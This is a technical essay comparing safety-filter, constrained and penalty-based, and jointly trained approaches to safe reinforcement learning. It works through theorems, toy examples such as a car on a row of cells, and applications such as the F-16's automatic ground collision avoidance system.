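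Engineers can also check the safety policy by itself. A valid filter keeps the system safe under any task policy, so they can focus on checking the filter and its assumptions, then replace or retrain the task policy without repeating the safety analysis. When a single network handles both jobs, retraining it to perform better may also change how it behaves near failure, so engineers have to retest the whole network.

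A filter computed before task training can also protect the machine during that training. Reinforcement learning algorithms learn the value of actions by trying them, so a policy that learns about danger from a penalty has to incur the penalty first. In the Safety Gymnasium simulations, a filter checked before each action whether the robot could still reach a safe stop, and no violations were recorded while the task policies learned.

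That count excludes the safety policy's training, which took place in a simulator. If the simulator is accurate, the task policy can also make its early mistakes there, where they cause no damage. The protection is most useful when the task policy has to learn on the real machine or keeps learning after deployment.

### The filtered MDP theorem

In work presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Oh and colleagues prove that a task policy trained behind a perfect filter does not end up far worse than the best safe policy. If it did, these advantages would matter little. The theorem compares two decision problems.

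The safety-critical MDP is an ordinary MDP with a failure set F. The policy must

maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] subject to Pr[ sₜ is outside F at every step t ] = 1.

The reward enters as an average, but safety must hold with probability 1. A gust of wind that occurs once in a million steps hardly changes the average. If an action would make failure unavoidable after such a gust, however, the policy may not take it. The set of allowed actions in a safe state s is

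A_safe(s) = { a : every state that can follow a lies in the safe set }.

The filtered MDP is the filtered environment with the safe set as its states. In state s, a proposed action a earns the reward r(s, φ(s, a)), where φ(s, a) is the action the filter φ lets through.

The theorem makes three claims, which need different assumptions.

| Claim | What it states | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe learning | Whatever task policies a learning algorithm produces during training, the system never leaves the safe set. | Every training run starts in the safe set, and the filter lets through only safe actions. |
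| Convergence | An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP. | The dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded. |
| Optimality | If a policy is within ε of the best return in the filtered MDP, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is safe and within ε of the best return in the safety-critical MDP. | The filter is perfect, so it also leaves every safe action unchanged. |

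The theorem also requires the safe set to be non-empty and closed, and adds technical conditions that make the probabilities well defined.

Learning is safe by induction, because the system starts in the safe set and each action the filter outputs keeps it there for another step. Convergence follows because the filtered MDP is itself an ordinary MDP. An existing convergence proof therefore applies with the filtered rewards and transitions, as long as the algorithm meets the proof's other conditions, such as trying enough actions in enough states.

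The proof of optimality compares two Bellman equations. In the safety-critical MDP, the highest return T satisfies

T(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[T(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows a. In the filtered MDP, it satisfies

T(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[T(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). As the proposal a runs through all possible actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the set A_safe(s). It never falls outside the set, because the filter lets through only safe actions, and it reaches every action in the set, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged. Both maxima therefore cover the same options, and the two equations are the same. The equation is a contraction, so it has only one solution, and the best return is equal in both problems. A task policy combined with the filter also carries out the same actions in both, so a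 shortfall of ε in one is a shortfall of ε in the other.

The car at (3, 2) illustrates the equality. Suppose the filter replaces a forbidden acceleration with braking, as the safety policy would. Proposals of speeds 1, 2 and 3 then produce speeds 1, 2 and 1, with returns of 2.71, 2.9 and 2.71. If the filter instead replaced the acceleration with holding speed, the returns would be 2.71, 2.9 and 2.9. The highest return is 2.9 in both cases, which is also the highest on the menu, so the definition of a perfect filter can leave the choice of replacement open.

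The theorem describes what a learner eventually reaches. Oh and colleagues leave open how quickly it gets there, and the choice of replacement might well affect the speed.

### What a smaller safe set would cost

The optimality claim depends on the filter being perfect on the whole safe set. If the designer knows only a smaller controlled invariant set and the filter keeps the system inside it, learning is still safe from any starting point in that smaller set. But the proof then shows only that the task policy approaches the best return available within the smaller set.

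The loss depends on the task. On an endless empty road, with the same reward and discount as before, a car starting from rest under a perfect filter accelerates to speed 3 and earns a return of 27.1. Under the filter that requires it to be able to stop within one further step, it never exceeds speed 1 and earns 10. If the task were to creep through a car park at speed 1, the second filter would not reduce the return.

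Leaving out a single state can reduce the return to 0. In another example by Miller and colleagues, an untrusted controller moves a machine back and forth between two harmless states and earns a reward of 1 at every step. The safety controller can hold the machine in the first state but would cause a failure if it took over in the second. A filter built around the safety controller therefore never lets the machine leave the first state, and the return is 0. Letting the untrusted controller run forever is safe and gives a return of 10 when γ = 0.9.

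The problem is the choice of safety controller. A safety policy computed from all the available actions would put both states in the safe set, because the untrusted controller's action is the safe one in the second state. The example therefore supports computing the safety policy rather than using an existing one. It also means that a nearly complete safe set does not guarantee a nearly optimal return. Although Oh and colleagues recommend using the most permissive filter available, their theorem does not limit how much return an imperfect filter may lose.

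### Training with the filter in place

The task policy needs no information about the filter, but it has to train with the filter in place. The learner records the action it proposed and the reward and next state that followed, even if the filter changed that action.

At (1, 2), for example, the car's only safe option is to slow to speed 1, so all three proposals have the same result. Training therefore doesn't favor any of them, and the learner may learn to propose speed 3. Such a policy is optimal with the filter but crashes without it, so Oh and colleagues deploy each task policy with the filter it trained with. Their theorem does not cover adding a filter to a task policy that was trained without one, in which case the policy may reach states that it rarely met in training.

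Training in the filtered environment discourages a task policy from juddering at the edge of the safe set only if juddering lowers its reward. If the designer's reward ignores jerky motion, an optimal policy may still give passengers an unpleasant ride. According to Hsu and colleagues, some researchers therefore add the safety value to the task reward, so that the policy learns to trigger the filter less often. This makes the task policy less separate from the safety policy, because its reward, as well as its set of available actions, then depends on the safety calculation.

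### Simplex and runtime assurance

Engineers separated safety from performance in this way long before Oh and colleagues proved their theorem. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" presents the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) describes as a switch between a high-assurance control subsystem and a high-performance one. The combined system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

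Sha illustrated the principle with a sorting program. A simple, formally verified sorting routine backs up a faster, more complicated one that may contain errors. The system checks the complicated routine's output and runs the simple routine if that output is wrong. The final list is correct whatever the complicated routine does, and the speed of the simple routine sets a lower bound on performance.

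A car cannot undo a turn of the wheel the way a computer can discard a badly sorted list. A control system therefore has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover, and the designer needs to know which states it can recover from. This is the dependence argument applied to a given controller instead of the best possible one.

Boeing used a similar pairing in the 777. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, its flight control software has a sophisticated new primary controller and an older secondary controller based on the 747's. Engineers keep the high-assurance part of a Simplex system simple so that they can apply formal methods to it, according to the same slides.

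Aerospace engineers use the term runtime assurance for systems that run an untrusted controller with a trusted one in reserve. Miller and colleagues count more than 200 papers on the subject since 2020, with applications including spacecraft docking and drones flying in formation.

This tradition supports building a trusted controller separately and keeping it while the task controllers change. But it favors simple controllers, while the theorem requires the largest possible safe set. A controller that is easy to verify may recover from fewer states, in which case the filter has to intervene earlier. To reduce this conflict, Hsu and colleagues describe learning a capable safety policy without trying to verify the network, and using it as the backup in a filter that checks each action by simulation. The guarantee then depends on the simulation, including its allowance for disturbances, so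 a poorly trained safety policy makes the filter more restrictive but not unsafe.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Runtime assurance has protected fighter pilots in service since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 from the human pilot, who is the task policy, when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that a quarter of the fighters the US Air Force lost over forty years were lost to controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

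The fallback is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity. A computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this manoeuvre now. It also scans a digital terrain map ahead of the aircraft, usually in a fan shape angled towards any turn. It divides the scanned area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each strip to form a single terrain profile. If the predicted path touches the profile, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

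This calculation uses no information about the mission, so a pilot can use the same recovery on a training flight or in combat, as we would expect from the reuse argument.

The Air Force had tried warning systems before. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so warnings often came when the pilot was already handling the situation, and pilots learned to ignore them. Pilots also failed to respond to some warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. In safety filter terms, the pilot is the warning system's fallback, and a slow or unreliable fallback requires early intervention. An automatic recovery can wait until the pilot could no longer avoid the collision.

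Automatic ground collision avoidance has a good record. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatalities from controlled flight into terrain, which make up 75% of F-16 fatalities. Tal Galaor, who heads the Israeli division of the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gave a newer count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and announced that Israel's F-16s would receive the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The US Navy will also begin fitting it to its carrier-based Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week (2026).

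Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and they cover its successes but not any needless recoveries or crashes it failed to prevent. They are still strong evidence that a safety policy with no knowledge of the task can work alongside a highly skilled task policy.

They are weaker evidence about which policy to build first. The system began in the mid-1980s as a safety measure for flight tests of an experimental automated attack system. This fits the safety-first argument, because engineers built the protection so that they could try out an unproven task controller. But pilots had flown the F-16 for decades before the Air Force fitted the system to the fleet, so the fielded version is an example of the safety-last design.

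### Does the F-16 put safety first?

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: the system must not prevent pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it is the lowest-ranked requirement. When two requirements conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority, so the system becomes inactive if an attempt to prevent a collision might harm the aircraft or obstruct the mission.

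This ranking matters because the real system has an imperfect map, an imperfect prediction and a single recovery manoeuvre, so it will sometimes interrupt a safe pilot or fail to stop one in danger. A perfect filter would not need the ranking, because it could prevent collisions without interfering with safe pilots. The designers of Auto GCAS chose to let the system fail to stop a pilot in danger more often in order to avoid interrupting safe ones. Oh and colleagues' theorem rules out this trade-off, because it guarantees safe learning only if the filter blocks every unsafe action.

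Both safety and military reasons support the designers' choice. According to the FAA VAIL Project, research has shown that operators switch off an automatic system that constantly interferes. Needless recoveries can also distract or disorient a pilot. Suppose a cautious system would prevent 98% of collisions if it were always on, but annoys pilots so much that they fly with it off half the time. It would then prevent 49% of collisions, fewer than a system that prevents 80% and stays on all the time.

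"Safety first" can mean that the designer computes the safety policy without reference to the task, or that safety takes priority whenever it conflicts with the task. Auto GCAS follows the first rule closely, since its recovery manoeuvre takes no account of the mission. It does not follow the second, because its designers used the mission to determine when the safety policy may act. One benefit is that pilots leave the system switched on.

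## The case for a single policy with a safety constraint or penalty

The safety-first design needs a safe set, which designers of complicated machines often cannot compute. The single-policy design can work without one, because the policy learns to avoid failure while it learns the task.

### Why one policy may be enough

Miller and colleagues argue for a single policy on practical grounds. A shield, or safety filter, requires a model of the machine and can require a lot of computation. Their method changes only the reward, so an engineer can use a standard learning algorithm without first working out which states are safe. A shield must also stay in place for as long as the machine operates, whereas a policy that has learned to act safely can run alone. The machine then needs only one network, with no second controller to maintain and no abrupt handovers between controllers.

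A single policy is also useful where no action is free of risk. Engineers often model gusts of wind with a normal distribution, which puts no upper limit on their strength. Suppose a gust has a one-in-ten-million chance each second of throwing a flying drone into a building, whatever its motors do. An hour's flight then carries a risk of about 0.036%, which many operators would accept. But if safety means avoiding failure with certainty, every state in the air is infeasible, because even an immediate landing takes a few seconds. The safe set then contains only states on the ground, so a perfect safety filter would never let the drone take off. For a machine that cannot stop somewhere safe, the safe set may be empty. A designer can enlarge the safe set by assuming that gusts stay below some limit, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the stronger gusts that cause these crashes.

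In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues object to yes-or-no safe sets because, in a random environment, even the best policy may have some chance of failing from a large share of the states. Their algorithm estimates this chance, φ, and trains one policy on an objective that weights the return by 1 − φ and the expected safety cost by φ. As failure becomes more likely, the policy's priority shifts from pursuing the task to limiting the damage.

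### Fixed penalties and early termination

The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward when the machine fails. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that earns an extra 10 in reward but carries a 1% risk of a crash. With a crash penalty of P, the shortcut adds 10 − 0.01P to the expected return, so an optimal policy takes it unless P exceeds 1,000. If the operator doubles the task reward, the threshold doubles to 2,000. A robot with a penalty of 1,500 would avoid the shortcut before the change and take it afterwards, even though the penalty stayed the same.

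If a crash really costs the operator 1,500, in the same units as the reward, this is the right behaviour. But a designer who wants to keep the risk below a certain level has to find a suitable penalty for each task. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, explain that no simple formula links the size of a penalty to the probability of staying safe.

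The usable range of penalty coefficients can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a safe region narrower than the circle. The robot accumulated very large penalties with a coefficient of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5.

Many designers also end the episode when the machine fails, so that a policy that crashes loses all the reward it could have earned later. This may not be enough to discourage crashing. The car at (3, 2) on the row of cells earned 3 by accelerating into a certain crash and 2.9 by driving on. A penalty of only 0.12 would have reversed that choice, because the crash was certain and came one step later.

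Ending the episode on failure can even make failure optimal. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1, a common way to encourage speed. The goal is two steps away, an unsafe state is one step away, and reaching either ends the episode. Entering the unsafe state gives a total reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives −2, so the optimal policy always enters the unsafe state. It would head for the goal only if the reward for entering the unsafe state were below −2.

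### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP replaces the penalty with a budget. The designer defines a safety cost c, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a limit d. The policy must

maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d.

Suppose the designer counts crashes without discounting and sets the limit d to 0.01. The policy may then cause an average of at most 0.01 crashes per episode, or about ten in 1,000 episodes. The constraint's main advantage over a fixed penalty is that doubling the task reward does not change this limit.

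Because the limit is an average, it does not guarantee safety from every state. With a limit of 0.01, a policy can always crash from 1% of starting positions if it never crashes from the other 99%. Discounting allows more crashes because later ones count less. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so the same limit allows about 27 such crashes in 1,000 episodes.

Paternain and colleagues want to limit the probability that an episode contains any failure at all. Learning algorithms cannot easily work with that probability, so they put a tighter limit on the average failure probability per step instead. To keep the risk within 1% over 100 steps, they require an average of at most 0.01% per step. The probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the per-step probabilities, which is then at most 1%. For tasks with no fixed end, their guarantee covers only a chosen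 period.

An optimal policy will often use the whole budget. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for constrained MDPs with finitely many states and actions, provided that every policy with the highest unconstrained return exceeds the limit. If a policy had some budget left, mixing in a little of a riskier policy with a higher return would raise its return. For example, if the shortcut carried a risk of 0.02, a robot with a budget of 0.01 would do best to take it in half of its episodes. The paper's training method builds on this theorem and deliberately raises the cost when a policy is safer than the limit requires.

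Experiments with a looser cost limit fit the theorem. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that several standard algorithms became significantly less safe on easier robot tasks with a cost limit of 15, and earned little extra reward. A designer should therefore expect as much failure as the limit allows, rather than treat the limit as a reserve for emergencies.

### The Lagrangian method

Lagrangian algorithms adjust the penalty automatically during training. They train the policy on the reward r − λc, where λ is a number called the multiplier, and repeat three steps:

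1. Run the current policy for several episodes and measure its average cost, J.
2. Adjust the policy to increase its return under the reward r − λc.
3. Replace λ with λ + α(J − d), or with zero if that is negative. The constant α sets how fast λ changes.

The multiplier λ rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy stays below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

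The robot takes the shortcut with a 2% risk as long as λ is below 500. Suppose the budget is 0.01 and α is 20,000, so that λ moves by 200 per round. The robot takes the shortcut for three rounds, while λ is 0, 200 and 400. When λ reaches 600, the robot stops taking it, the cost falls to zero, and λ drops back to 400. λ then alternates between 400 and 600. The robot takes the shortcut half the time, which meets the budget on average but exceeds it in every second round. If the shortcut becomes twice as valuable, λ climbs to around 1,000 without anyone resetting it.

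A neural network changes more gradually than this robot, but its cost can still swing above and below the limit. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trace the problem to step 3, which reacts late because it adds up past excesses. They add a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. The two terms damped the swings and reduced violations in Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks.

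Proofs that the ordinary method converges assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. As Stooke and colleagues point out, training may therefore pass through many policies that exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect. So the method protects machines that run the finished policy better than machines used for training.

A budget of zero is also a problem because the average cost cannot fall below zero, so λ rises after every crash and never comes down.

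### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep the cost near the limit during training as well. Before each update, the algorithm estimates how small changes in the network's parameters would affect the return and the cost. It then picks the change that raises the predicted return most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. It calculates a new multiplier for every update, so there is no lag. If no policy that close to the old one is predicted to meet the limit, the algorithm takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost without regard to the reward.

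In simulation, CPO held the cost close to the limit. A Lagrangian method overshot it when the four-legged robot learned to run, because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. The proven guarantee for CPO is much weaker than this result. It allows the cost to exceed the budget by

√(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ limits how far one update may change the policy. To find ε, one lets the new policy choose a single action in each state and takes the largest resulting change in expected cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is 1,400ε. Even an ε of 0.001 would permit 1.4 extra crashes per episode, which is no restriction at all if a crash ends the episode.

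CPO did less well in later tests. Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed it. *SB-TRPO* measured the directions of CPO's updates and found that most were at right angles to the direction of higher reward or pointed away from it, which indicates that CPO spent much of its training in recovery.

### A penalty large enough for any task

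Nangue Tasse and colleagues return to fixed penalties and ask how large one must be to make the optimal policy safe whatever the task. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between R_min, which is zero or less, and R_max, which is zero or more. Their answer, the Minmax penalty, is

(R_max − R_min) · D / C,

or the size of R_min if that is larger.

D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish an episode, among policies that are certain to finish. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the risk. Each pair of policies has a largest difference in failure probability across states, and C is the smallest of these differences. The definition excludes pairs that are equally safe in every state, since they would make C 0.

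The proof extends the shortcut calculation. Compared with the safest policy, a less safe one is at least C more likely to fail from some state, so a penalty of P lowers its expected return from that state by at least C × P more. It can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D in task reward. When P exceeds the Minmax penalty, the loss is always larger than the gain. With rewards between −1 and 1, D = 50 and C = 0.01, the penalty must exceed 10,000.

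The theorem requires that every failure end the episode, that rewards be undiscounted, and that C be greater than zero. "Safe" here means having the lowest achievable probability of failure, which may be above zero in some environments. The result can therefore be used under unbounded noise, where no policy can guarantee zero risk.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. This cannot hold for every task, because the policy needs no penalty when the most rewarding route is also the safest. The formula gives a sufficient penalty, which may be far larger than necessary. In a small grid world with lava, large penalties slowed learning.

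Engineers can rarely calculate D and C for a complicated machine. The algorithm in *ROSARL* therefore sets the penalty using the gap between the highest and lowest values the learner has estimated so far, and treats C as 1. *ROSARL* tests the algorithm on a Safety Gym task in which a robot has to reach goals among hazards and any collision ends the episode. The robot failed far less often than robots trained with CPO or a Lagrangian method, both with a cost limit of zero, but it also earned a lower return. These results support the algorithm but not the theorem's guarantee, which does not cover an estimated penalty.

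### Alternating task and safety updates

Some recent work keeps a single network but trains it on the task and on safety in separate steps. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, trained a network to copy an expert driver in a racing simulation. After each step towards the expert's actions, the algorithm takes up to eight steps that move the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. A safety filter, whose fallback is to brake and steer back to the centre line, supplies these safe actions during training, but the finished network drives without the filter.

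Separate steps avoid a bias that comes from adding a penalty to the task objective. Suppose the expert's action is 3 and the largest safe action is 2. If a network minimises the action's squared distance from 3 plus λ times its squared excess over 2, it outputs 2 + 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 10, the action is 2.09, and no finite λ brings it down to 2. With separate steps, the algorithm can repeat the safety correction until the action is as close to 2 as the designer wants.

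In the racing simulation, the alternating method produced far fewer violations, such as leaving the track, at nearly the same speed.

| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitation plus penalty, best weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Imitation plus penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Alternating steps, weight 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

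Cao and Borrelli prove that the network's actions become safe in the training states if each safety step moves the actions mostly in the intended direction and the number of safety steps per round keeps growing. The first condition did not hold in racing. The filter corrected the action in only 6% to 7.5% of the states, but the network uses the same parameters in all of them, so 88% to 95% of the squared change in actions occurred in states that needed no correction.

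The improvement came from the training data. The network drove during training, so safer driving took it to different states, where the expert's actions were safer to copy. Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by imitation alone on data from an alternating run, and these committed violations in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for networks trained on data from an ordinary imitation run.

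This method lacks one advantage of a single policy because it needs a filter, and therefore a model of the car, during training. The trained network can run without the filter, but Cao and Borrelli call a filter at run time a sensible fallback because their guarantee covers only the training states.

The algorithm in *SafeAdapt* (2026) also follows each task step with a safety correction, which moves the network's parameters back into a region that it has already certified. Any policy in this region acts safely in every state on a list of safety-critical states, but the certificate does not cover other states.

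### When the two updates conflict

The main objection to a single policy is that training for the task can undo training for safety, because both change the same parameters. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, define this conflict in terms of g, the direction of parameter change that raises the return fastest, and h, the direction that lowers the risk fastest. The two conflict when their inner product is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. A small step along g then raises the risk, and a small step along h lowers the return.

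Suppose a network has two parameters, and its gradients for raising return and lowering risk are g = (4, 0) and h = (−1, 1). These conflict, since their inner product is −4. Averaging them gives the update (1.5, 0.5), whose inner product with h is −1, so the policy becomes more dangerous. Weights of 0.25 on g and 0.75 on h would raise the return and lower the risk. But if g shrinks to (1, 0) later in training, the same weights lower the return, so a fixed penalty that works at one stage of training can fail at another.

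Hao and colleagues remove from each direction the part that opposes the other. In the example, (4, 0) becomes (2, 2) and (−1, 1) becomes (0, 1). Any mixture of the two new directions improves both objectives if the step is small enough. Their proof assumes that g and h are measured exactly and that return and risk vary smoothly with the parameters. When g and h are almost exactly opposite, little remains of either after the correction, so the algorithm follows h alone. In a simulation of emergency braking, the method stayed safe from every state they evaluated and on average came within 1.05% of the best possible performance.

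The constraint has no effect while the policy's cost is well below the limit, as *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) notes. Fan and colleagues locate the conflict between reward and cost near the limit, where changes that earn more reward also add cost. The best policy often lies exactly on the limit, so successful training moves the policy towards this conflict. At such an optimum, g and h generally point in opposite directions, because otherwise a small change could raise the return without adding cost.

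A separate safety policy would not remove this trade-off, because a designer who computes the safe set first has only settled it in advance.

The objection is stronger when the two updates concern different states. Braking near a wall and accelerating on an open road are compatible, but a shared network may learn one at the expense of the other. In the racing experiment, most of the safety correction affected states that did not need it. The method of Hao and colleagues only partly prevents such interference, because it lowers the average risk across starting states, which can fall while one state becomes more dangerous. If the safety policy has its own parameters, training the task policy cannot change how the safety policy acts.

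## The case for learning both policies together, or adding safety last

When the safety policy has its own parameters, the designer still has to decide when to train it. On the row of cells, a computer could check every state before anyone chose a reward. But a neural network learns only from the states in its training data, and the states a machine visits depend largely on its task policy. Some designers therefore train both policies together. Others start with the task policy, because it takes longer to train or because they already have one, and then fit a safety filter to it.

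### Dual policy iteration

Li and colleagues' dual policy iteration improves the two policies in turn. Each round has four steps:

1. For every state and action, compute the lowest margin that the system will meet in the worst case if it takes this action and then follows the current safety policy.
2. In every state, change the safety policy to the action with the highest such value. The computer runs steps 1 and 2 n times before moving on.
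3. Compute the worst-case return of the current task policy.
4. In every state where the safety values allow at least one action, change the task policy to the most rewarding of the allowed actions. In all other states, copy the safety policy.

Suppose the car on the row of cells starts with a safety policy that holds its speed. The policy changes an action only when this raises its value. Every crash has a margin of −1 and ends the run. In the first improvement, the safety policy learns to stop from speed 1, so the task policy may drive at speed 1. In the second, it learns to slow down from speed 2, so the task policy may also drive at speed 2 if there are enough free cells. After the third, the task policy has every option in the table of allowed speeds. With n = 1, the task policy gains these speeds over three rounds.

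Step 4 gives the task policy two objectives. Inside the safe set, it maximises the return using only allowed actions. Outside, it maximises the safety value. The worst disturbance will eventually cause a failure there, so Li and colleagues consider it pointless to pursue reward. The safety policy keeps the violation small and steers back to the safe set if the disturbance allows it. In the doomed state (2, 3), for example, full braking takes the car one cell past the edge of the free road, while holding speed for one step before braking takes it four cells past.

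This rule is strict when the worst disturbance is unlikely. A drone would abandon its delivery because a rare gust could bring it down, even if it had a 99% chance of arriving safely.

Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to optimal policies when there are finitely many states, actions and disturbances, and these together determine the next state. Safety improvements never lower safety values, so the safe set available to the task policy never shrinks. Once it stops growing, the allowed actions are fixed, and the remaining steps solve an ordinary decision problem without a safety constraint. In a finite problem, joint training therefore reaches the same result as computing the safety policy first.

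### Why the order matters for neural networks

The number n determines how far the safety policy progresses before the task policy changes. With n = 3, the car's full table is ready before the first task update. A large enough n always turns dual policy iteration into the safety-first design.

Li and colleagues say that training the safety value before the task policy works well when a table can hold every state, but they warn against it for neural networks. The two are then trained on different data, which may lead to poor performance. For example, a safety network trained only on a car at city speeds may be wrong about motorway speeds. Training may even steer the task policy towards such errors, because a dangerous shortcut that the network wrongly rates as safe can earn more reward than any safe route.

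Their deep-learning version, DRAC, trains the two policies together with two simulated adversaries, one to cause failures and one to lower the return. They tested it on a cart balancing a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, and repeated the training five times. The adversaries could push the cart with up to half the force of its motor and disturb the car's controls by up to a quarter of their range. Two other methods, which trained without disturbances, stayed safe when undisturbed but broke the safety limits under attack. Two more, which added a reward bonus for staying safe, broke the limits even without an attack. Only DRAC and a simpler version of it stayed safe throughout.

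DRAC had an advantage in these tests because it had trained against the same adversaries. None of the competing methods trained a safety value first and a task policy afterwards, so the experiments do not test the warning about that order. DRAC also enforces the restriction to allowed actions with a Lagrange multiplier in the task policy's objective, so the task policy still has to balance reward against safety, as in the single-policy design.

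### Learning from recorded failures

Designers can also start with safety and keep improving it during task training. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) does this for robots with unknown dynamics. It begins with recorded failures, which a person can stage under supervision or take from the robot's earlier tasks. The recordings do not have to show the new task being completed. The algorithm uses them to train a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of a future failure and gives less weight to later ones. It also trains a recovery policy to minimise that estimate.

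The task policy then starts learning. If the critic's estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. After every step, the algorithm updates the critic and both policies. The task policy learns from the action it proposed, as in a filtered environment, so it can learn what happens when its proposal is blocked.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared this method with five earlier ones in six simulated settings, including moving blocks without toppling their neighbours. It traded off task successes against failures 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. On a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images, it was 3 times more efficient. All five earlier methods trained a single policy for both reward and safety. The comparison therefore supports using two policies, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training safety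 early and how much from updating it later.

The critic can reject safe actions because it estimates the risk of the combined system, in which the task policy keeps acting whenever the filter allows it. Suppose the car has six free cells ahead and accelerates from speed 2 to speed 3. The safety policy could still stop the car in time, but a half-trained task policy might keep going until it crashed, so the critic may reject the acceleration.

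### What RECREG proves

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) corrects this by estimating the risk of an action as if the safety policy took over immediately afterwards. Goodall and Belardinelli train this safety policy, which they call the backup policy, at the same time as the task policy. As the backup policy improves, the set of actions the filter allows approaches the largest set that the risk limit permits.

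The designer chooses a limit ε on the probability that a run ever fails, and gives each step t a limit εₜ, with the εₜ adding up to at most ε. The filter allows a task action at step t if the probability of failure would be below εₜ with the backup policy in control after that action.

This limits the total risk because each failure can be assigned to the last task action before it. The backup policy chose every action between that one and the failure, so the task action's share of the risk is less than its εₜ, and the shares add up to at most ε. The argument works for any task policy and doesn't require the best backup policy.

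The theorem has a gap, however, because it also allows the backup policy to start with a risk of almost ε. Suppose ε is 5%, a run lasts ten steps, and the first step carries an unavoidable risk of 4.9%. The limit per step is 0.5%, so the task policy may then take nine actions with a risk of 0.49% each, which brings the total risk to about 9%. To keep the total below 5%, the designer must subtract the initial risk from ε before dividing the remainder among the steps.

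How the risk budget is divided also affects performance. Suppose the delivery robot with two shortcuts is allowed to fail on at most 1% of trips, and each shortcut has a risk of just under 1%. If a trip has 100 steps and each step gets an equal share of the budget, the limit per step is 0.01% and the robot can take neither shortcut. Goodall and Belardinelli call equal shares overly conservative and describe a running budget that subtracts only the risk already taken. With that budget, the robot could take one shortcut but not both.

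How safe the system is during training depends on what the designer knows:

- If the transition probabilities are known, the computer finds the backup policy and the safe actions before task training begins. The limit then holds from the first episode, and the method is in effect a safety-first design.
- If the algorithm has to estimate the probabilities, the guarantee applies only after it has tried every action in every state many times. With 100 states, a horizon of 10 steps and a permitted error of 0.01, the bound is on the order of 100 million tries per action and state, before constants and a logarithm.
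- Without a model, the algorithm learns the risks directly from experience, and the proof covers only the policies it eventually converges to.

Joint training therefore cannot replace advance knowledge as a source of protection during learning.

Goodall and Belardinelli also prove that the task policy converges to the best policy within the limits for each step. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, bounded nonnegative rewards, and a known number of steps within which any excessive risk shows up. The algorithm gives blocked actions a value of zero, so the task policy learns to stop proposing them when a safe action can earn reward.

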